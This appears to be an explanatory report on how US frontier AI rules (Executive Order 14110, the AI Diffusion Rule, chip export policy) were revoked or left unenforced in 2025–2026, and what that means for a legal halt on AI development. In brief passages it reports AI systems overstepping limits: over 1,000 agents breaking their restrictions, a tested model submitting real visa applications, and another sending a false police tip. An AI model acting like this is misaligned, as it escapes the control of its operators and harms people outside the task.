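# The rollback of frontier AI rules in 2025 and 2026, and what it means for a halt built on existing law

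## What a halt would need from national law, and how laws are undone

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Between October 2023 and January 2025, the United States and the European Union adopted their first binding rules for these models. The United States, which had controlled exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, also issued a rule extending those controls to most of the world. Over the next two years, governments revoked one of these rules, declined to enforce another and postponed parts of a third, while US federal politicians tried to override state AI laws. These reversals matter to people who want to stop AI development beyond a certain level, because some of their plans treat the existing laws as first steps.

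### The idea of a halt

A halt is a legally enforced stop to the development of AI beyond a set level, in one country or worldwide, for a fixed or an open-ended period. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants a global one. Its Technical Governance Team argues in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that companies may soon build systems that outperform people at nearly everything, that nobody knows how to inspect or reliably shape the goals of such systems, and that the likely result is human extinction. A moratorium, lasting decades if need be, would give people time to solve the problem. One critic, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, wants to slow down but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first,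 that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can build it safely. Governments have not supported a halt either. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States would "encourage" superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports, though he seems to have used the word to mean AI. The British government turned down a request for a ban from more than 70 members of Parliament, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

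MIRI concedes that the political will for a halt does not exist, so it asks for something smaller, an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt on demand. Building one would not commit a government to using it, and a government that fears terrorism more than rogue AI could still want one. MIRI's *Summary* of the research agenda describes how a disaster, or the fear of one, might lead to a short pause, perhaps in the United States alone. The pause would give diplomats time to negotiate a long moratorium, under which narrow AI for medicine and biology could continue. MIRI also acknowledges that the switch is hard to build, delays the benefits of AI, and leaves open what should follow the halt.

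*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill from Sanders and Casar, also proposes a halt. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced development until a new federal agency has working rules, and make it US policy to seek agreements abroad. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, justifies the bill by the security incidents of 2026, above all one in July in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and worked together to break their restrictions. The bill has not left committee. Sanders plans to revive it in the Congress that convenes in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

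### Six building blocks and their state at the start of 2025

Whoever orders a halt needs six legal powers and institutions to make it hold: knowledge of who trains what, a count of chips and a licence for them, tests of models, the power to order a stop, penalties, and a counterpart abroad. These are also useful for measures short of a halt. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei's outline for legislation includes independent tests and a government power to block unsafe models.

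A halt would need governments to know who is training what. In January 2025, the closest existing rule was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed in October 2023. It required developers to report very large training runs to the Commerce Department, and organisations to report any very large chip clusters they held. The companies supplied these figures themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to check such claims, finds that no jurisdiction it examined had an independent technical means of verifying them.

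Governments can monitor chips more easily than code. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives three reasons: the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one of the key machines for producing them, and a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips draws as much power as a small city. The rule closest to what a halt would need was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips to most of the world. It did not restrict chips inside the United States.

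Testing depended largely on consent. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to examine their models before and after release. The EU's AI Act went further by requiring providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but the providers run the tests themselves, and the duty began only in August 2025. Testing in the United States still depends on consent. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release.

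No US statute in early 2025 gave an official express authority to stop a training run. MIRI's agenda lists as an open research question whether a president could halt AI development "tomorrow", and under what powers. California's SB 1047 would have partly filled this gap by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The closest enacted power was Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It covers models that a company sells or offers in the EU, so a developer who trains a model elsewhere and keeps it in-house could stay largely out of its reach.

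Penalties varied widely with the law behind the rule. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 drew on the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which a person who wilfully withholds information risks a fine of $10,000 or a year in prison. That fine is negligible for a company that spends billions on chips. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Sanders–Casar bill would also allow twenty years in prison, and would add what its sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

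There was almost no international law for a halt to build on. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in September 2024, but it sets no limit on training, lets its parties exempt national security activities, and had not entered into force. China had not signed, which is a serious problem for a halt because MIRI itself thinks a pause by the United States alone would hold only as long as the American lead did.

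Research on algorithms falls outside all six. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips. If Anyone Builds It suggests making it illegal to publish some of this research without an export licence, but US export rules in 2025 exempted published research.

### Training-compute thresholds

Most of these rules need a way to identify the models they cover, and legislators have generally chosen the amount of computation used in training. A training-compute threshold is the number of computing operations above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes two measures that people often confuse. FLOP (floating-point operations) counts the calculations in a whole training run, while FLOPS counts how many a machine can do each second.

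Executive Order 14110's reporting duty for clusters began at 10^20 operations a second. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of 2025, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a cluster at that threshold holds roughly 100,000 of them. At the $30,000 a chip that If Anyone Builds It quotes, the chips alone cost $3 billion. The order's threshold for reporting a training run was 10^26 operations, which this cluster would reach in a million seconds, or 11.6 days, at full speed. Real training runs get less than the rated speed out of their chips, and at a third of it the run would take about five weeks. With only 1,000 chips it would take more than three years even at full speed, so in practice the threshold applies to only a handful of rich companies.

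*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or their verification, and finds that only four specify a numerical threshold for their prohibitions. The thresholds range from 10^24 operations, in MIRI's draft international agreement, to 10^27. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports a pause threshold of 10^25 for the Sanders–Casar bill, but the sponsors' own summary gives no figure.

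| Training compute | Where the line appears | Time on the example cluster at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Prohibition in MIRI's draft agreement | 2.8 hours |
| 10^25 | EU presumption of "systemic risk"; pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, according to Landes | 28 hours |
| 10^26 | Reporting under Executive Order 14110 | 11.6 days |
| 10^27 | Prohibition in two other proposals | 116 days |

Regulators can apply a training-compute threshold before training starts, when there is no model to test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the burden on everyone else is small because only a few companies can do frontier runs, once or twice a year each. But thresholds become outdated quickly. Training compute at the frontier has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, or risen tenfold in about twenty months,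 so a threshold that caught nobody when officials set it soon catches many. Meanwhile, better algorithms make models below it more capable. Developers can also get around thresholds. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for AI after training, finds that no existing threshold regime attaches a duty to inference, the computation a developer uses to run a finished model. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how developers can stay under a threshold and still get frontier capability, by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding a model, or using far more computation for inference. These methods would weaken a reporting rule, but they could defeat the purpose of a halt.

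### How each kind of law comes undone

The measures that a halt could have built on in early 2025 included presidential instructions, agency rules and legislation, and who can undo each one depends on which kind it is.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | How | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The sitting president | Signs a new order | A day |
| Agency regulation | The agency, Congress or a court | New rulemaking, a joint resolution, or a judgment | Months to years; export rules much faster |
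| US statute | Congress, or a court on constitutional grounds | New act through both houses, with the president's signature or a two-thirds override | Years, if at all |
| State statute | The state legislature, Congress or a court | Repeal, a federal act that displaces it, or a judgment | One legislative session, or years |
| EU regulation | European Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal; the EU's Court of Justice | Amending regulation or annulment | Often one to two years, less in an urgent procedure |
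| Treaty | Any party, for itself | Written notice | Often three to twelve months |

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. Revoking one does not by itself repeal the regulations that agencies adopted in response, but anything they had only planned to do stops.

Regulations are usually harder to undo, because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 makes an agency go through much the same steps to repeal a rule as to adopt it. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and gives its reasons, and the Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that courts may strike down a repeal that the agency justifies poorly. Export controls are the most important exception here, because Congress freed them from most of these steps. The Commerce Department can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency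 has considered public comments, and can withdraw one just as quickly. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can also cancel a recent regulation with a simple majority in each house and the president's signature, which bars the agency from issuing one that is substantially the same.

A statute is hard to repeal, chiefly because most bills need sixty of the hundred senators to end debate. As Landes points out, only Congress could repeal the superintelligence ban once it was enacted. But Congress can also weaken a statute without repealing it, by refusing money to the agency in charge or by letting the law expire, as it can with the Defense Production Act, which needs periodic renewal.

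State laws can also be undone by preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Stricter state laws survive if Congress sets a minimum standard (a "floor") but not if it sets a maximum (a "ceiling"). A president cannot preempt a state law with an executive order alone, though he can tell the Justice Department to sue the state.

An EU regulation directly binds people in all member states. The Commission must propose any change to it, and Parliament and a qualified majority of governments in the Council must then agree. Some details are easier to change. For example, the Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's compute threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

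Treaties are often less durable than they look because they let members withdraw. A state can leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons on three months' notice. The United States gave notice under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in February 2019 and had left by August. Two-thirds of the Senate must consent before the United States joins a treaty, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate.

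### On the books, binding, enforced

A rule can be lost without being repealed, though repeal is the most visible way. A rule exists once the competent body has adopted it, applies from its start date, and is enforced when an authority checks compliance and acts against violators. These stages can be a year or more apart. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission's power to fine the providers of those models came a year after that. Legislators can still postpone a rule before its start date, and affected companies have good reason to ask them to.

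After that date, officials can still choose not to enforce a rule. The clearest American example is a law unrelated to frontier models, passed by Congress in April 2024, that forced the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to US app stores. The Supreme Court upheld it on 17 January 2025, and the deadline passed two days later. On 20 January President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and then kept extending the order, although Congress had not repealed the law. Private parties can rarely make an agency act in such a case, since the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts will generally not review a decision not to enforce.

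For most laws, a 75-day lapse in enforcement does little lasting harm. But under a halt, the cluster in the example above could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in that time, even at a third of its rated speed, and the model would still exist when enforcement resumed.

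## Revoking an executive order: the end of Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Section 4.2 was the important part for frontier AI. It required American companies, for the first time, to tell the federal government about the most powerful models they were training or planned to train. Most of the order covered other subjects, such as civil rights, immigration and the government's own use of AI.

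### What companies had to report

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. The company had to report its current and planned training and how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy), how it guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model fail or misbehave.

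The duty to share test results was weak because Section 4.2 did not oblige companies to run any tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had to write guidance for the testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. NIST's guidance on the misuse of these models was still in its second draft when the order ended.

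The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threatened national security or public health. One of the order's examples was evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards against misuse.

That definition is of little use before a model is trained, so the order relied on the amount of computation used in training until the Secretary chose other criteria. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A thousand H100 chips could reach the lower figure in about 28 hours at full speed, so many universities and biotech firms could train a model above it. The order also required anyone with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second,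 in one data centre and linked by fast networks, to report its location and total computing power.

By public estimates, few if any finished models had used 10^26 operations in training by January 2025. The reporting duty therefore mattered mainly for planned runs, which are also the ones a government would need to know about to order a halt.

Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose rules that would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Biden's message to Congress (*House Document 118-75*) tied this part to a separate legal basis, the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when the order ended.

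Developers did start reporting. At the end of January 2024, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies would begin giving the government their safety-test results, and Commerce ran a pilot survey that year. The Defense Production Act keeps such information confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how complete the reports were.

### A rule that Commerce never finished

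In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys the defence industry, proposed to turn this into a permanent regulation. According to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, a company would notify BIS every quarter if it was training a model or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds. A covered company with nothing to report would have to confirm that too, so BIS could have noticed if a company simply stopped reporting. BIS would then send questions about the possession and security of model weights and the results of red-team tests, according to Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024).

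The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) thought that no more than fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds. It argued that the government needed the information to ensure that these systems were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were unlikely to fall into the hands of foreign adversaries. Some commenters wanted the rule to do more. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, asked for a confidential channel through which employees could report problems and a registry of large collections of chips. The registry would have supplied much of the chip count that a halt needs.

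The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. Biden had 101 days left in office, and Commerce did not issue a final rule in that time. A final rule would have taken longer to remove than the order. But the new Congress could have overturned a rule finished that late under the Congressional Review Act, which would have barred BIS from issuing a similar one later. Leaving the proposal unfinished avoided that risk.

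### Whether the Defense Production Act reached this far

Some critics had objected from the start that Biden lacked the power to demand these reports. The Defense Production Act mainly lets a president put defence orders ahead of civilian ones and expand the supply of things the military needs. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, describes it as a Cold War law meant to ensure the nation's defence. Section 705 of the Act allows the president to gather information needed to administer it. The critics argued that checking the safety of a commercial chatbot, which the military has not ordered, has nothing to do with administering a law on defence supplies. They could also point to *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance.

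The government could reasonably answer that BIS had used section 705 for decades to survey industries such as shipbuilding and semiconductors, and that its proposal would have amended the regulations for those surveys. The Act's definition of national defence also includes the protection of critical infrastructure. The order relied on this, and described the purpose of the reports as ensuring the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

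The disagreement is over whether the government was surveying an industry that matters for defence or supervising a consumer technology. Questions about clusters and training plans resemble an ordinary industrial survey. The demand for safety-test results is harder to defend on that basis, particularly for tests of whether a model could copy itself. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order. Even on the government's reading, section 705 would have allowed it only to ask questions.

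### The revocation

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The new order also required White House officials to review what agencies had done under the cancelled orders. Its general criticism of "radical practices" in government did not address AI.

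Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, gave the reasons three days later. It made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy and called for AI systems free of "ideological bias". It directed the president's advisers on science, AI and national security to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Executive Order 14110. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed. If that took time, they had to give companies every available exemption in the meantime.

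In a fact sheet, the White House called Biden's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" and said they would stifle private innovation. That is hard to reconcile with the reporting duties, which applied to a handful of the world's richest companies and did not prohibit anything. The administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 gave a more plausible reason, that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The administration was objecting that the rules could lead to stricter ones, which is the same reason reporting rules are useful to anyone who hopes to build a halt on them.

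The reporting duties were probably also hurt by sharing an order with Biden's policies on civil rights and "equity", which Trump had campaigned against. In January 2021, Trump had ordered the government to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, and his 2025 revocations left that order in place. Its narrow focus on foreign hackers may have helped it survive a change of party when the broader order did not, though two cases are thin evidence.

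### Losses and survivors

The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports from developers and cluster owners, which left the draft BIS rule without a purpose, but it did not change the Defense Production Act. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) explains that Biden had directed Commerce to use authority the Act already provided. Another president could therefore order the same reports by executive order, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act, and would face the same legal objection. Any new reports would follow a gap of at least two years, during which developers trained several generations of models.

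The US AI Safety Institute survived because Biden's order had not created it. Commerce had set it up within NIST in November 2023, using powers the department already had, and its testing agreements were voluntary. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The center kept testing models, focusing more on cyberattacks, biological weapons and foreign systems such as China's DeepSeek.

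The institution has since weakened in other ways. According to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the center has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that staff now also have to report informally to a White House office. The administration recently renamed the center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match Trump's preferred word for AI.

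Agency guidance largely survived the revocation, since it had never bound anyone outside government. In July 2024 NIST published the advice on secure software development for dual-use foundation models that Biden's order had called for, and NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) still list it. The Office of Management and Budget replaced Biden's instructions on how agencies use AI, but kept the requirement for each agency to have a chief AI officer.

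### What developers must report in December 2026

Federal agencies can still demand documents from a company they are investigating, as they can in any industry, but no federal rule requires developers to report training runs routinely. The table lists the closest federal equivalent in December 2026 for each duty in section 4.2. It also covers incidents, which the order did not.

| Subject of the report | Under Executive Order 14110 | Federal position in December 2026 |
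|---|---|---|
| Current and planned training runs | Required above 10^26 operations | No standing duty |
| Possession and security of weights | Required | No standing duty |
| Safety-test results | Required, if the company had run the tests | Voluntary sharing of models before release |
| Location and size of large clusters | Required above 10^20 operations a second | No standing duty |
| Incidents with a model | No duty | The White House demands immediate disclosure but has named no penalty |

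The voluntary sharing comes from Executive Order 14409, which the White House published in June 2026 as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. A developer may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier outline had allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The final order explicitly rules out licensing or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order. Trump issued the new order after revoking Biden's, so concern about dangerous capabilities seems to have continued under the new government, although the compulsory reports ended.

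### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole arrangement.

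Unlike Executive Order 14110, the accord calls for an outside evaluator, but the reports go to the company's own board. Nobody has to tell the government about a planned training run, a cluster or a failed test, so the accord does little to close the gap in the government's knowledge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method. The Associated Press points out that companies can also limit an evaluator's access or end the relationship. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

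Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's Amodei, one of its signatories, welcomed it but thinks it is not enough. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argued on 30 November that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. He wants Congress to require risk assessments that also cover models a company trains and uses only in-house. The accord leaves room for such a law, saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

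### The demand for incident reports

Within two weeks of the accord, the White House asked for something closer to a reporting duty. Anthropic had disclosed that a model being tested, which was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form, had found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. In response, the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump had just created, said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

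The statement sounded compulsory because it called disclosure a national security duty, but the reporting on it, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, mentioned no sanction or way to check compliance. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, according to Stan's (2026) *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting system. A month later he was still describing progress on national standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

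NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices the day after that first meeting. Their useful definition of a "control incident" covers cases where an AI agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and so compromises the limits its operator set, even if no outsider is harmed. The agencies also want reports of near misses. Hoefer expects such records to show which safeguards fail repeatedly, but he warns that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew, which gives companies a reason to keep voluntary reports vague.

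For a halt, incident reports are a poor substitute for notice of training runs, because they arrive only after a model has misbehaved, and only if the developer notices. Under Section 4.2, officials would have learned about a model before training began. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but the company didn't detect it until late September and reported it to the police in early October.

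Congress could make reporting compulsory. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But it would apply only to systems that a company offers to others and would exclude incidents during structured testing, so it might well have missed the visa applications. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would also require incident reports, and that its Democratic co-author was rewriting it in November. *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam) explains that these proposals are not yet law and that the binding duties come from states such as California, where large developers have had to report critical incidents since January 2026.

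## Declining to enforce a regulation: the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department's BIS published on 15 January 2025, would have limited where in the world anyone could assemble large numbers of advanced AI chips, whereas Executive Order 14110 only asked companies for information. The rule was a regulation, so Trump could not cancel it with a signature when he took office five days later. In May 2025 the department announced instead that it would not enforce the rule, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months.

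### What the rule required

Before 2025, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, including China, Russia and places from which chips might reach them. Since November 2023 they had also needed one to supply a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, wherever the company operated. As Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains, the new rule extended the licence requirement to the whole world. BIS made exceptions, mostly by country.

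Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies, including Japan, France and the United Kingdom, were exempt from the restrictions. About 120 countries faced caps on chip imports. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other adversaries could not buy the chips. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were exempt, so chips for a data centre in Poland, for example, would have counted against a cap.

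BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits an operation, an Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. A country in the middle group could import up to 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. It could double that cap by signing a security agreement with the United States. A single cluster of 100,000 H100s would have used up the doubled cap.

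The caps had two exceptions. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these orders did not count towards the national limit. BIS could also approve trusted data-centre companies to import chips without a licence for each shipment. A company from the United States or an allied country could get approval to build in most of the world if it kept at least three-quarters of its computing power in those countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the basic security obligations for approved data centres would have begun in January 2026.

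The rule also contained the first US export control on model weights. Chip controls do little good if someone can copy a finished model to another country, and a developer's weights fit on a few hard drives. BIS therefore required a licence to export the weights of closed models, whose developers keep them private, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The control also covered weights that companies produced abroad with American chips. In addition, as GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains, companies would have had to treat some training of controlled models as a warning sign and check whether the finished weights might go to a country that needed a licence. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, is Congress's audit agency.)

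Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* says the rule aimed to keep the means of training advanced AI from adversaries and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The rule was not meant to stop AI development, and it did not limit what American companies trained at home. But its licensing system would have shown officials where large numbers of chips went, and its caps would have concentrated frontier training in fewer countries, so a halt would have needed the agreement of fewer governments.

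### Two days before the deadline

BIS made the rule effective on 13 January 2025 but gave exporters until 15 May to comply. It said in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that companies needed the time to learn the rule and comment on it. Because of the delay, the new administration inherited a rule that nobody yet had to follow.

On 13 May, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, and promised to formally rescind and replace it. The department called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and BIS complained that it was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". The complaint had some merit, since the rule ran to 41 pages of the Federal Register and combined country groups, caps, three new licence exceptions and two kinds of trusted data centre. Morrison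 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that chip companies and allied governments had also protested.

The timing also suited the president's diplomacy. Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day of the press release, at the start of a tour during which American companies announced plans for very large data centres there and in the United Arab Emirates. Those plans would have been hard to fit under the 50,000-chip caps that the rule set for both countries, though the department did not give diplomacy as a reason.

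BIS could have withdrawn the rule at once by publishing a short notice instead of using a press release. But officials would then have had to decide which parts to keep, and they had not agreed on a replacement. Non-enforcement let the department drop the rule in 2025 and put off deciding what should follow. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) records that BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and had withdrawn the replacement by 13 March.

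### What non-enforcement left in doubt

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect. The Commerce Department answered that it had only begun the process of rescission and had told the public how it would use its discretion. In May 2026 GAO agreed that the rescission had only begun, but rejected the argument about discretion. It reasoned that an agency may choose which violations to pursue first, or postpone penalties while the underlying duty continues, but Commerce had suspended the duties of everyone the rule covered. The department had also predicted a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". GAO concluded that Commerce should have sent the announcement to Congress before it took effect.

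Since Commerce had not done so, Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect and that they should keep checking their transactions against it. The government has five years to bring a case under the export control statute, so a later administration could in theory have punished companies for exporting without a licence after May 2025. A company would have had a good defence in the press release, which Pillsbury thought exporters had arguably relied on.

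The decision had little practical effect, because GAO cannot order an agency to enforce anything. Congress could have passed a resolution against the non-enforcement policy, but it would have needed Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. A lawsuit would have been difficult too. In *Heckler v. Chaney* the Supreme Court left open whether courts could review a refusal to enforce so sweeping that the agency had abandoned its duty. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from most judicial review, and it did not require the bureau to adopt this rule. The exporters with the clearest stake also had no reason to sue.

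The damage to older controls was more serious. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS had moved the 2023 control on sales of the most powerful chips to Chinese-owned companies into the new worldwide licence requirement. After the press release, exporters could not tell whether the older control had lapsed as well. If it had, a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Singapore could have bought Nvidia's best chips without a licence. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS settled the question only on 31 May 2026, more than a year later, when it issued guidance that the 2023 control still applied.

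The number of chips that went to such subsidiaries in the meantime is not public. Alper (2026), in *Sens. Warren and Kim blast Trump*, reported for Reuters that the possible loophole may have led companies to export processors as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell. The guidance did not undo those sales, because it allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using, until further notice, the chips they already had.

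Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) argued in July that the announcement had also undercut a rule for chip factories. Under that rule, manufacturers such as TSMC had to presume that advanced chips needed an export licence unless they had checked the customer. The presumption was useful only if the chips did need a licence, and for many destinations that requirement came from the Diffusion Rule. The senators are political opponents of the administration, but BIS later added a separate worldwide licence requirement for these transfers, which suggests the gap was real. The older controls became vulnerable because BIS had made them depend on a newer and more controversial rule, and a halt built by adding to existing controls could run the same risk.

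### Selling H200s to China

While the Diffusion Rule's status was unresolved, the administration also loosened the controls on China itself. The H200 is an Nvidia chip with about the same processing speed as the H100 and more memory. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial. Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow the sales, and on 13 January BIS switched to case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs on chips of the same performance at the same time.

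The Federal Register (2026) sets out the new policy's conditions. A seller must show that total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States, and that the Chinese orders will not take factory capacity away from American ones. The buyer must screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely.

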